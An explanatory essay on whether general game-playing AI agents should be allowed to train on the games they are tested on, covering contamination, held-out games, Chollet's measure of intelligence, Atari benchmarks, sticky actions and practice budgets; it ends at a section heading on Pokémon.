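# Should a general AI agent be allowed to train on the games it is tested on?

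## What a game test measures and how an agent comes to know a game

A general game-playing agent is a computer program that can play many different games, including games its developers did not have in mind. Researchers wrote programs for single games, such as chess and draughts, in the 1950s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could play only chess. Critics objected that every new game needed a new program, while a person who knows chess can also learn poker. The field of general game playing took up that objection. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) sets out the field's classic standard, that a system should play any game once it has the rules. A Stanford University group organises competitions in which programs receive the rules in a formal language and have to work out how to play. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes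 a harder standard, that an agent should be able to learn any game people might design for other people, and do so about as well as a human player with the same time and experience.

Games suit this kind of testing because they take few resources to run and are scored automatically. But an agent is most likely to have already encountered the best-known games. A high score on *Tetris* or *Pokémon* may come from skill at working out unfamiliar games or from long experience with that game. Whether developers should be allowed to train an agent on the games in its test depends a good deal on which of these the test is meant to measure.

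### Two kinds of agent

Some agents learn a game by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The agent starts by moving more or less at random, and the game gives a reward for progress. After each batch of play, a training program adjusts the agent's network to make the moves that led to reward more likely. This can continue for billions of moves. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) trained agents this way on *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through three acts. It trained a separate network for each of six characters, over 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions each. In November 2026 the networks won 62% to 77% of games at the highest difficulty, while human players of all levels won 11% to 20% of the games they uploaded. This is a clear example of targeted training, which developers carry out to raise the score on a particular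 game or benchmark.

The other main kind of agent is a language model, or a vision-language model that takes in images as well as text. Such a model has already been through pretraining, a first, broad stage of training on very large amounts of text, images or video, some of which may be about games. It can attempt a game it has never played because it can read the instructions and recognise a ladder or a locked door.

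Both kinds of agent have played *Slay the Spire 2*. SpireZero, which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, learned the game purely from its own play, without human games or a language model. On an older version of the game, it wins 60% of the time, while the strongest language-model agent wins 35%. But SpireZero's network takes in cards, relics and enemies and can't read a chessboard, whereas a language model could try chess next without being rebuilt.

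Many systems mix the two approaches. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini that Google trained further on recorded human play, and then by trial and error, so that it could operate a keyboard and mouse in three-dimensional games. The extra training mattered a great deal, because a model can know about games without being able to play them well. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), two Gemini models without the extra training completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in the games used to train SIMA 2.

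### The conditions of a test

A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that gives it the game state, stores its notes, offers it tools and sends its moves. For the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, the harness in *lmgame-Bench* (2025) replaces the screen image with a text table giving the position of every box and wall. It can also record recent moves and lessons from past failures. Without the harness, 40% of the runs by models that accept images did no better than random play, while 86.7% of runs with it beat random play.

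Timing can greatly affect a model's score. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, report a test of 100 small games in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them when they ran in real time and 75% when they paused while the model chose its move. A score therefore depends on the whole set-up as well as the model, so scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

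A held-out game is one that developers keep out of an agent's training so that they can use it for testing. A new level usually keeps the controls and rules of the old ones, but a new title may change both, so it matters which of these they held out. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports separate results for unseen layouts of the game an agent trained on and for a different game.

It also matters which stage of training developers held the game out from. SIMA 2's developers excluded a set of Minecraft tasks from its gameplay training, and the agent still managed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories. But Minecraft is one of the most written-about games, and *SIMA 2* credits the general knowledge that the agent inherited from Gemini. The result is good evidence that skill with the controls carried over to a new game, but much weaker evidence of how the agent would do in a game that Gemini's training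 didn't cover.

The practice budget is the amount of play, time or data that an agent or person may use on a game before or during scoring. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, each human participant got a single two-minute episode of each game, and the models got two minutes of game time per run. But the game paused every second for the models, and many of them spent at least 20 minutes on what people finished in two. The choice of unit can therefore favour one side. Measured in moves, an agent can get far more practice than a person. A game with one of AlphaDefect's characters takes about 800 decisions, so even the smallest of AlphaDefect's training budgets is equivalent to some 1.6 million full games, more than any person could play in a lifetime.

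The first-contact test, at the other extreme, scores an agent on its first play of a game. People are hard to test this way because they learn so quickly. SIMA 2's developers found that newcomers stopped being naive after two or three tasks, so they used only first attempts for their human comparison. On a sample of the tasks, the newcomers succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA, another held-out game.

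### From general knowledge to the exact level

Exposure is any contact with a game before the test, from reading a guide to playing the exact level. Forms of exposure can be roughly ranked by how much they reduce the work the agent must do during the test.

The weakest form is general knowledge of the world, such as that keys open doors, fire hurts, and unsupported things fall. Human players have this knowledge too, and a language model could hardly work without it.

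An agent can also know how a new game works from experience of similar games. *OmniGameArena* (2026) used twelve games that its developers had built from scratch. Models shown screenshots could not name any of the games, but they correctly described how half of them worked.

Written guides and forum posts go further, because they contain the answers to a particular game's puzzles. In *Pokémon Red*, guards block the way into one city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 could recite this solution before starting the game, whereas a child has to stumble on it. Leading models in the study knew nearly all the steps needed to finish the official Pokémon games, but under 30% of the steps in two little-documented games made by fans. In play, an agent that soon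 left the starting town and won its first battle in *Pokémon Red* never got out of the first town in the fan-made *Pokémon Brown*. Prior knowledge may not account for the whole gap, because *Brown*, unlike *Red*, requires the player to walk to a neighbouring town to get a first Pokémon.

Gameplay video shows how each place looks and when to make each jump, which text mostly leaves out. An agent can also learn the controls from video if developers work out which buttons the player was pressing. *NitroGen* (2026) did this for 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. On games it had not seen, the resulting agent did up to 52% better, in relative terms, than agents trained from scratch. Video of the test game itself would presumably help more than this video of other games did.

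Play on the same title is even stronger exposure, since the agent can try things and see what follows. The strongest is play on the exact level or with the exact random seed. A seed is the number from which a game generates its chance events, so the same seed and the same moves always give the same cards in the same order. An agent that has played a seed before may have learned what is coming, and one that can read the seed during the test can calculate what is coming without any practice. Chen and colleagues prevented both by testing the networks on seeds they had not played in training and hiding from them everything that a human player could not see.

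This order is only approximate. A walkthrough is useless to SpireZero, which cannot read. In many famous games, the steps are no longer distinct because the levels never change. The first level of *Super Mario Bros.* is the same in every copy, so any video of someone playing it shows the exact test.

Developers control the stronger forms fairly well, since having an agent play a billion moves of a game is a deliberate choice, and they can keep a list of the levels and seeds used in training. The weaker forms are mostly unintentional and occur when pretraining data includes walkthroughs, fan transcripts and public video. Companies could try to filter these out, but a tester has little means of checking because, as Ying and colleagues point out, the training data are undisclosed. Mistakes also happen between these extremes. The developers of the first SIMA agent held several games out of its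 training in how to act, but they had already tuned its image-reading components on pictures from some of them, according to Luo and colleagues.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, names two kinds of preparation that come too close to the test, and the benchmark's official ranking tries to exclude both. Task-specific overfitting means preparing an agent with knowledge of the games it will be scored on, as when a developer lets an agent practise a maze for a week and then tests it on that maze. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for a benchmark's style of game without using the test games, as when a developer generates 100,000 mazes with the benchmark's colours, controls and scoring, trains the agent on them, and then tests it on a maze it has never seen. The second agent has learned to solve mazes, and its score is misleading only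 if someone takes it as a sign of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar kind of game.

By the same reasoning, exposure is contamination only when it makes a score mean something other than what the test is meant to measure. A week in the maze contaminates a test of how fast an agent can explore, but not a test of whether the agent can run that maze without a mistake.

### Five agents with the same score

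A score can reflect at least three things: mastery, or how well the agent plays this game now; speed of learning, or how little practice it needed to get there; and generality, or how well it would do on games it has not encountered. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, warns that developers can use unlimited training data to achieve mastery, which hides how well the system generalises.

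Suppose five agents each score 80 out of 100 on the same famous platform game, in which a character runs and jumps through obstacle courses. The test uses half the game's levels.

- The *newcomer* is a pretrained model whose developers removed all material about platform games from its data. The scored run is its first.
- The *genre player* practised on forty other platform games, with this one held out.
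- The *guide reader* is an ordinary pretrained model. Its data included walkthroughs of the game, but it has never played.
- The *practised agent* made a billion moves in the half of the game that the test does not use.
- The *rehearsed agent* made a billion moves on the test levels themselves.

| Agent | Mastery of this game | Speed of learning | Ability on new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Good | Fast, since it learned the game during the test | Promising, but from a single game |
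| Genre player | Good | Fast for this game, after long practice on others | Likely for platform games, unknown beyond them |
| Guide reader | Good | Unknown | Unknown |
| Practised agent | Good, even on levels new to it | Slow | Not shown |
| Rehearsed agent | Good on these levels only | Slow | Not shown |

The number 80 by itself is evidence only for the mastery column, and it overstates the mastery of the rehearsed agent, which may have memorised a sequence of button presses. Moving one enemy might be enough to make that agent fail. The practised agent's skill is less fragile, though it may still depend on the rules staying the same. Wang and colleagues report that when an update to *Slay the Spire 2* rebalanced 40 cards, the SpireZero network for the character most affected fell from winning 55% of its games to 21%. Training on a further 300 million decisions recovered only 10 of the 34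 lost percentage points.

The guide reader is the hardest case and the most common among today's language models. If it walks straight to a hidden exit, it may have inferred the exit from the layout of the level or recalled it from a walkthrough, and the score is the same either way. Its score of 80 does show that it can turn what it knows into well-timed jumps, which the plain Gemini models mostly could not do. To rule out recall, a tester would have to give it a game that no one has written about.

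The newcomer has the best claim to generality, but that claim rests on one game, where ordinary knowledge of falling and jumping helps a lot. It might do badly at a card game. The genre player's 80 is partly due to its practice on forty other games, so how fast it seems to learn depends on whether the practice budget counts them.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent may train on its test games. Some say no, because a general agent must be able to cope with the unfamiliar, and only a game that is new to it can test that. Others say yes, because people also become good at games through practice, and mastering a hard game is an achievement however the agent learned it. Still others would let an agent train on any number of games, provided it is scored on different ones.

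## The case for testing only on games the agent has never met

The demand that test games be new to the agent is older than language models. Barney Pell, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made it in *METAGAME* (1992), when the strongest game programs hardly learned at all. He argued that winning at a well-known game is poor evidence of a program's intelligence, because its programmers have usually analysed the game themselves and built in what they found.

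### The programmer's analysis and the program's

Pell illustrated this with a thought experiment he called the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher is about to receive the rules of a game that a group of people and programs already play well. The researcher has a fixed amount of time to write a program that will play against members of this group, and earns money according to how many games the program wins or draws.

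Pell asked what advice the field could give the researcher. If the game was chess, the researcher could use Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. For a game with no champion program, most of the advice began with finding a human expert. Programs that search through possible moves need a formula for judging positions, and a person has to choose what goes into it. Even for a program that stores every possible position, a person has to work out how to list the positions and which ones are impossible or mirror images of others.

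The criticism also applied to learning programs, because most of them learned from strong opponents. Pell's example was the passed pawn, a chess pawn that no enemy pawn can stop from becoming a queen. Getting it there takes many careful moves, so two beginner programs playing each other would rarely see it happen and would not learn that passed pawns are valuable.

DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against copies of itself, with no human games to learn from. But it needed the rules before training began, and then millions of practice games. *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, a Scientific American essay on testing AI with unfamiliar rules, points out that AlphaZero could not play a game it had not learned.

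Pell proposed a tournament of games that did not exist when the developers wrote their programs. A generator program would produce new games from an agreed class, such as chess-like games with the same rules for both sides. The competing programs would receive the rules, study them without human help and play one another many times. Pell suggested 24 hours of study before the competition, 20 minutes for each game and 3 minutes between games.

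Pell wanted the generator to be public. If human designers invented the games, developers would have to guess what they might come up with, and those guesses would make the results harder to interpret. With a public generator, everyone knows what kind of game to expect. But developers can also use it to produce as many practice games as they like, which makes domain-specific overfitting possible. Pell relied on the class of games being too varied for anyone to analyse every game in it.

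The time limit is a weaker safeguard now than it was in 1992. Pell already worried that a limit in hours would favour powerful computers. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, running on thousands of specialised chips, overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. A developer with that much hardware could enter an untrained program of the same kind and let it play millions of games against itself within the 24 hours. The program would win because it had practised so much, even though the game was new and nobody had helped.

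### Rules revealed at the start of play

The General Game Playing competition, which began at Stanford in 2005, put much of Pell's idea into practice with far shorter time limits. IEEE Spectrum reported in early 2015 that each program had 5 or 10 minutes to study an unfamiliar game and one minute for each move. The rules were written in Game Description Language, a formal language in which the rules of chess take four pages. Michael Genesereth, the Stanford computer scientist who shaped the field, asked, as Pell had, whether the intelligence of a program that follows a recipe lies in the program or in the programmer who invented the recipe.

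The earliest entrants mostly tried to keep their own options open and limit their opponent's, and they struggled against people in 2005. From 2007, programs used Monte Carlo search, which plays out many random games from the current position and picks the move that most often leads to a win. As of 2015, people had not beaten the programs again.

More than ten years ago, programs without anything like general intelligence were already outplaying people at some new games. A program given a formal rulebook can simulate the game exactly and make up for a poor understanding of it by trying thousands of continuations. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* notes that most modern video games offer no simulation fast and accurate enough for this. A new game is a demanding test only if the tester also controls what else the agent receives, such as a formal rulebook.

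The Scientific American essay proposes giving the rules in ordinary English instead of the formal language. In its "Gardner test", named after the magazine's puzzle writer Martin Gardner, an AI system would receive the rules when the game begins and would fail if it broke even one. Language models can partly make up for the missing formal description by writing one themselves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn a game into a computer program, then used conventional search on that program. The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented for the study.

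In 2015, Lehman and Miikkulainen proposed testing an agent on a varied set of video games that nobody had announced in advance. The agent would have to complete the games with only the information that a human player gets.

### Skill that developers can buy

AlphaZero had shown that a program could do without human analysis if it had enough practice. ARC Prize's warning that unlimited training data can hide how well a system generalises goes back to François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a given task by supplying built-in knowledge or training data.

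Chollet thinks people take such skill for intelligence because they judge machines as they judge one another. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, which they could have used to learn something else. This inference fails for a machine that became good at chess in some other way, and much of the intelligence was then in the researchers who built it.

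Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His formula has four main ingredients.

- *Scope* is the range of tasks that the measure covers.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of a good solution that the system cannot get from its training material. It is 0 if the simplest solution to the training levels also solves the test levels, and 1 if the training levels are no help at all.
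- *Priors* are the useful knowledge that the system has before it starts on the task, as a share of what a full solution requires.
- *Experience* is the useful information that the system receives while learning, on the same scale. A thousand hours in an empty corridor add almost nothing.

For each task, the formula divides the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. It then averages the results over the tasks in scope and possible courses of training, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. Here is the division, with invented numbers, for four of the five agents that scored 80 on the platform game.

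| Agent | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Guide reader | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Practised agent | 0.6 | 0 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Rehearsed agent | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need to see the same useful information many times before learning from it. The rehearsed agent gets 0 because it trained on the test levels and had nothing left to work out.

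Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real game, because Chollet measures the size of a solution by the shortest computer program that could produce it, and no general method exists for finding that program. This is a large part of the case for unseen games. If testers could measure how much an agent's earlier training contributed to its score, they could subtract that and use any game. Since they can't, the safest course is to keep the agent's exposure to the test game as close to zero as possible.

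Chollet also defines a stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, which is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. Suppose a developer knows that the test includes levels with icy floors and writes a routine for sliding, but never lets the agent train on ice. An ordinary held-out test would accept these levels because they are new to the agent. Yet the agent copes because its developer anticipated the ice, which is what Pell complained about. To prevent this, a tester has to keep the games away from the developers as well as out of the training data. That includes developers who write the harness, since they could put the advice about ice in a prompt instead.

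Chollet's argument applies when developers present a score on one game as evidence that their agent could cope with others. It isn't an objection to training a program for a task that someone wants done, and he calls task performance a perfectly good measure when the task itself is the goal.

### Any game in the shop

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, has long been interested in games as a measure of machine intelligence, and co-wrote *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011). In a paper from early 2026, he and his colleagues proposed that an agent should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, or on Apple's App Store, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. The agent must not have trained on the games, and it gets only as much playing time as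 a person would need, which NYU Tandon puts at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player.

The time an agent is given to play affects what the test can measure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, used a much shorter limit for one milestone, matching a human novice at a randomly selected computer game after less than ten minutes of play. Ten minutes may be enough to show whether an agent can grasp the controls and the goal. Over tens of hours, a tester can also see whether the agent keeps improving, and the NYU summary describes continued improvement as a particular weakness of language models. Both limits are short by the standards of reinforcement learning. According to the survey, the original Atari-playing network, which beat professional game testers at 47% of its games, had hundreds of hours of practice.

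Togelius and his colleagues wrote that if a language model of the time played a game it had not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". They described the hundred-game challenge as one that researchers were "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes Togelius from a March 2026 interview about testing language models on an updated game benchmark: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

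That was a fair reading of the evidence then, because in February 2026 Ying and colleagues had found that models scored below 10% of the human average on most of the games in their study. But failure is no longer almost certain. During 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games rose from under 1% to 99.9%. Those are puzzle games built for a benchmark, though, whereas the hundred-game proposal covers commercial games that can take days to finish.

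Agents have improved at commercial games too, but mostly at games that were not new. In the AI Village, a project that gives several AI agents a computer each and a shared chat, seven agents once spent a week trying to complete as many games as possible. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that they won none. In June 2026, the project's log at AI Digest recorded twelve different wins in four days by one agent, Claude Opus 4.6. These included perfect scores in *Colossal Cave Adventure* and *Infidel*, text adventures from the 1970s and 1980s. Players published solutions to both decades ago, so the agent may have seen them in pretraining even if it looked nothing up while playing.

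The same doubt applies to a more recent success. *【実体験】生成AIはすでに「パラドゲー」すらクリアできる* (FUN, 2026), an October 2026 article on a Japanese games site, describes how its writer let an AI system operate a PC and finish a historical strategy game from the publisher Paradox. That is much closer to what Togelius and his colleagues had in mind than a puzzle on a small grid. But players have written very detailed guides to Paradox's games, and the run was not a test on an unseen game.

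### What people bring to a new game

People bring general knowledge of the world to a new game, and many have already played dozens of similar ones. Togelius and his colleagues acknowledge this when they describe well-designed games as "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". If a person can draw on twenty years of experience while the agent must start with none, comparing their playing times is unfair to the agent.

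In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues measured how much some kinds of prior knowledge help people play an unfamiliar game. They made versions of a simple platform game that worked the same way but looked different. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable pictures. In others, objects no longer stood out from the background, or things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 minutes on the hardest versions. They had relied heavily on very general expectations, such as that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

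The researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning agent. Changing the game's textures doubled the time people took to finish, but the agent did about as well as before because it had no prior expectations about how the game should look.

A large part of the human advantage in a new game comes from earlier learning, but probably not all of it. Popular Science reports that a curiosity-driven reinforcement-learning agent needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. People playing with most visual cues removed were still much faster, although they kept other advantages, such as knowing how to explore and what players generally have to do in a game.

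Stripping the familiar cues from every game would make the comparison fairer, but only by making people worse, and nobody would choose to play the resulting games. Chollet instead proposes matching the prior knowledge of people and agents. He built the first ARC benchmark around a stated list of things that people know from birth or learn very early: how objects hold together and move, the idea that some things act with a goal, simple counting, and basic geometry. Designers can then make tasks that require this knowledge and as little else as possible.

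Matching what human and AI players already know is easier when the AI starts blank than when it is a language model, which has read about far more games than any person has played. A tester can't remove what the model has learned from reading, but can design games in which it doesn't help. Those games have to leave out shops, health bars, magic swords and most of the other things that games borrow from one another, which are common in games on Steam. Chollet's approach therefore gives a fairer comparison, but on rather artificial games. The hundred-game proposal uses games that people really play, without controlling for what either side already knows.

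The objection does weaken the most extreme version of the view, that an agent should know nothing about games. If human players may use their general knowledge and experience of other games, it is reasonable to let the agent do so too. But a tester can still fairly insist that the agent has had no contact with the test game, including its guides and gameplay videos.

### Certifying that a game is new

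When a test takes its games from bestseller lists, it is hard to verify that an agent has never encountered them. Games reach Steam's top 100 because many people buy or play them, and those people write guides and upload videos that may end up in training data. Some of the most played titles, such as *Dota 2*, have been out for more than a decade. AI companies keep their training data private, so a tester who finds no sign that a model retains information about a game still cannot be sure that the model wasn't trained on it.

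Testers could use only games released after a model's training data ends. This would help, but previews, demos and early-access versions often circulate for months before a release, and a model with web access could read the first guides within hours. Testers would also need people to play the same games for comparison. If a skilled player needs 30 hours for each game, one person would need 3,000 hours to complete a 100-game test, and the testers would have to start again with new games for the next model.

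The programmer vjeux uses a version of this rule in a much smaller challenge. *10k challenge can ai finish a game* offers $10,000 for an AI system that can beat *Gambonanza* without any prior knowledge of it. *Gambonanza* is a turn-based game inspired by chess, with an element of chance that makes each attempt different. vjeux beat it in around two hours on a first, casual try.

The AI system may only look at the screen and use the mouse, and no human may help once the game has started. Entrants can prepare any software and prompts that contain nothing specific to the game. The system may search the web for how to build a chess program, but not for how to win at *Gambonanza*. To claim the prize, entrants must submit the whole conversation, their code and a trace of the winning run.

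These rules deal well with the harness and web searches because both leave a record that vjeux can check, but pretraining leaves no such record. vjeux reserves the right to switch to a similar game if the rules and strategies of *Gambonanza* get into models' training data, though an outsider can't know for sure when that has happened. The prize also gives people a reason to write about the game.

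The rules require the system to win without the game program closing, but they do not limit how many attempts it makes in that session or how long it takes. It could spend 200 hours on what took vjeux two and still collect the money. Such a winner would have learned an unfamiliar game without help, which is most of what Pell wanted, but more slowly than the human pace that Togelius and his colleagues require. As of August 2026, vjeux had announced no winner on the challenge's page, and the offer has no expiry date.

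## The case for letting an agent train on the test game

Many researchers would see nothing wrong with an agent that practised *Gambonanza* for 200 hours before winning. For more than a decade, reinforcement learning researchers have usually trained an agent on a game at length and then scored it on the same game, and they have reasons to think this does no harm.

One reason to let an agent train on the test game is that researchers' claims are often about a learning method rather than the agent it produces. They can't find out whether a method can learn *Breakout*, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, without letting it train on the game. A ban on training would leave them nothing to test, since a new network moves more or less at random. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a summary of the best-known experiment of this kind, asks how an agent could learn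 such a game "totally from scratch".

Other claims are about mastery, and people also master games by practising. Having played thousands of games doesn't make a chess champion's skill less impressive. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, write that Google DeepMind's earlier work showed that AI "could master any game given a clear objective and enough training". That overstates the evidence, which covers only the games DeepMind tried. But they describe DeepMind's newer agents, such as SIMA 2, as an attempt to answer a different question, whether AI can deal with any game world as a person would.

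People also learn a game by reading guides, watching stronger players and replaying levels they failed. If an agent may do none of this, comparing it with an experienced player is unfair to the agent. This is a good argument against treating practice as cheating, but it doesn't settle how much practice is reasonable.

### A fresh start on every game

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into a test for general agents. The console had over 500 games of many kinds, simple enough for the programs of the time to make some progress on. Other people had designed them to entertain players, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit their own methods. The agent sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions and receives a reward when its score goes up.

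The test works as follows.

1. The researchers choose one learning algorithm and fix its settings, such as how often the agent tries a random action. Bellemare and colleagues did this on five games before they turned to 50 others.
2. The agent starts on a game with no experience of it and plays 5,000 rounds of up to five minutes each, learning as it goes. That is at most 17 days of play.
3. The researchers switch the learning off and average the agent's score over another 500 rounds of the same game.
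4. They start again with an untrained agent on the next game, using the same algorithm and settings.

Only the algorithm and its settings therefore have to work on every game. Nothing an agent learns in *Space Invaders* carries over to the next game, where training starts from scratch. Luo and colleagues distinguish reusing a learning algorithm in this way from reusing a trained network. DreamerV3 (2025) is a recent example of reusing the algorithm. It handled more than 150 tasks with a single training configuration but learned a separate model for each.

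In the first results, learning agents did better than simple fixed or random behaviour in only 40 of 55 games. In a few of the others, including *Tennis*, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that did not play could not lose points.

In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the screen image as input and estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. They trained a new network for each of 49 games, with about 38 days of game time each. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds without sound or the chance to pause.

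To compare games with very different scoring systems, Mnih and colleagues converted each score to a percentage:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN scored above 75 in 29 of the 49 games, on a scale where random play gets 0 and the tester gets 100. In *Breakout*, it found the best strategy, digging a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks. It did worst in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an exploration game that takes much more planning.

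An agent that learns from reward has trouble with *Montezuma's Revenge* because it may need hundreds of correct actions to earn its first points. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by giving the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent also adjusted how much it explored according to what was working in each game. It was the first to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard set.

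Agent57 passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames of practice, or about two and a half years of play at 60 frames a second. The last game, *Skiing*, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. *Skiing* gives no reward until the end of a run, when it penalises the player for every missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of its earlier moves were mistakes.

Two years later, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues improved Agent57's learning method in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). Their agent, MEME, passed the human benchmark in all 57 games within 390 million frames.

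| Player | Games | Practice per game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 49 | About 2 hours | Sets the 100% level |
| DQN (2015) | 49 | About 38 days | Above 75% in 29 games |
| Agent57 (2020) | 57 | Up to 41 years | Above the human benchmark in all 57 |
| MEME (2022) | 57 | Up to 75 days | Above the human benchmark in all 57 |

The worst results matter more than the average when judging whether one method can learn many different games. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent, had a higher average than Agent57 but fell short of the human benchmark in six games. It scored 27,469% in *Beam Rider* and did no better than random play in *Venture*. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also capped each game's score at 100% before averaging, so that a huge score in one game could not make up for failure in another. With the cap, Agent57 averaged 100% and MuZero about 90%.

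### Replaying memorised moves

The original Atari test had a flaw that let a program score well without learning to play. The console had no source of randomness, so every round began in the same state, and the same joystick movements always had the same result. A program could search for one good sequence of moves and repeat it without using the image on the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues used a program they called the Brute to demonstrate the problem in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). The Brute records the action sequences it has tried and their scores. It follows the best sequence so far, occasionally tries a random change, and keeps any change that helps. In an earlier experiment, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

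Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the controls slightly unreliable. At every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The delay is short, and only one new action in 64 is still waiting after three frames. A player watching the screen can adjust, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong because the game is no longer in the state the next move was meant for.

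Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. These are the algorithms' average scores in three of the five games they used.

| Game | Brute, normal controls | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal controls | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

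With normal controls, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell sharply, while DQN's hardly changed. DQN had evidently learned to respond to what was on the screen, but nobody could have distinguished the two kinds of program by their original scores.

Mnih and colleagues had already guarded against memorisation by making the agent wait for a random time at the start of each test round. Machado and colleagues point out that this leaves the rest of the round predictable, so programs like the Brute still do well.

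Sticky actions rule out only the crudest kind of memorisation. The agent still trains on the mazes and enemies it will meet in the test, and it may rely on details that a person would ignore. To check for that, researchers have to alter the games themselves, which newer software such as *JAXtari* (2026) makes easier.

### A limit of two hours

Chollet objected to this kind of test because developers can produce skill through unlimited training. One answer is to limit the training. In the Atari 100k benchmark, which goes back to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), an agent may train on each of 26 games for only 100,000 actions. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. That is about as much practice as the human player DQN was compared with had.

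With a fixed practice budget, developers cannot raise the score just by training the agent longer. They have to find a method that learns more from the same two hours. This is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, although the agent still trains on the test game.

However, the limit does not count what the agent learned beforehand, which matters little for a network that starts untrained but a great deal for a language model. It also does not count computation, and some agents use their two hours to learn a simulation of the game and then do much of their practice in it.

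The budget also leaves out what the developers have learned. Researchers have used the same 26 games since 2019, and each failed attempt can teach them something about which settings work. Machado and colleagues warned about this problem in the full Atari set, where some researchers had chosen their settings using all the games and others had tuned them separately for each game.

Average scores on Atari 100k are now above the human level. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 110.4%. Unlike the traditional procedure, its system uses a single model for all 26 games. STORM, an earlier method, scored 114.2% when the same researchers ran it, but needed about twice as much storage.

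In some games, though, agents remain far behind people. The table compares the scores of SimPLe, the 2019 paper's method, with the best scores that *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reported for two of the games in November 2026.

| Game | Random play | SimPLe (2019) | Best in the 2026 paper | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 185 | 617 | 1,204 | 7,128 |
| *Amidar* | 12 | 74 | 292 | 1,720 |

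On the percentage scale, the 2026 scores are only about 15% and 16%. An agent can therefore score above 100% overall and still do very poorly in individual games, as MuZero did. To address this, some papers also count the games in which the agent beats the human score, as *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) does.

Kapturowski and colleagues think such a small budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games where rewards are easy to find, and they doubt that an agent starting from scratch can learn some of the others in two hours. They prefer to fix the target, such as the human score in all 57 games, and count how much practice an agent needs to reach it. Both approaches include the amount of practice in the result, which the early contests for the highest score did not encourage.

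Researchers still use Atari regularly in late 2026, but mostly to study how efficiently agents learn, or how they learn under harder conditions. *Physical Atari* (2026), for example, has robots learn in real time. The protections are still not universal, and *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) runs Atari 100k without sticky actions.

### Specialists and language models at Pokémon

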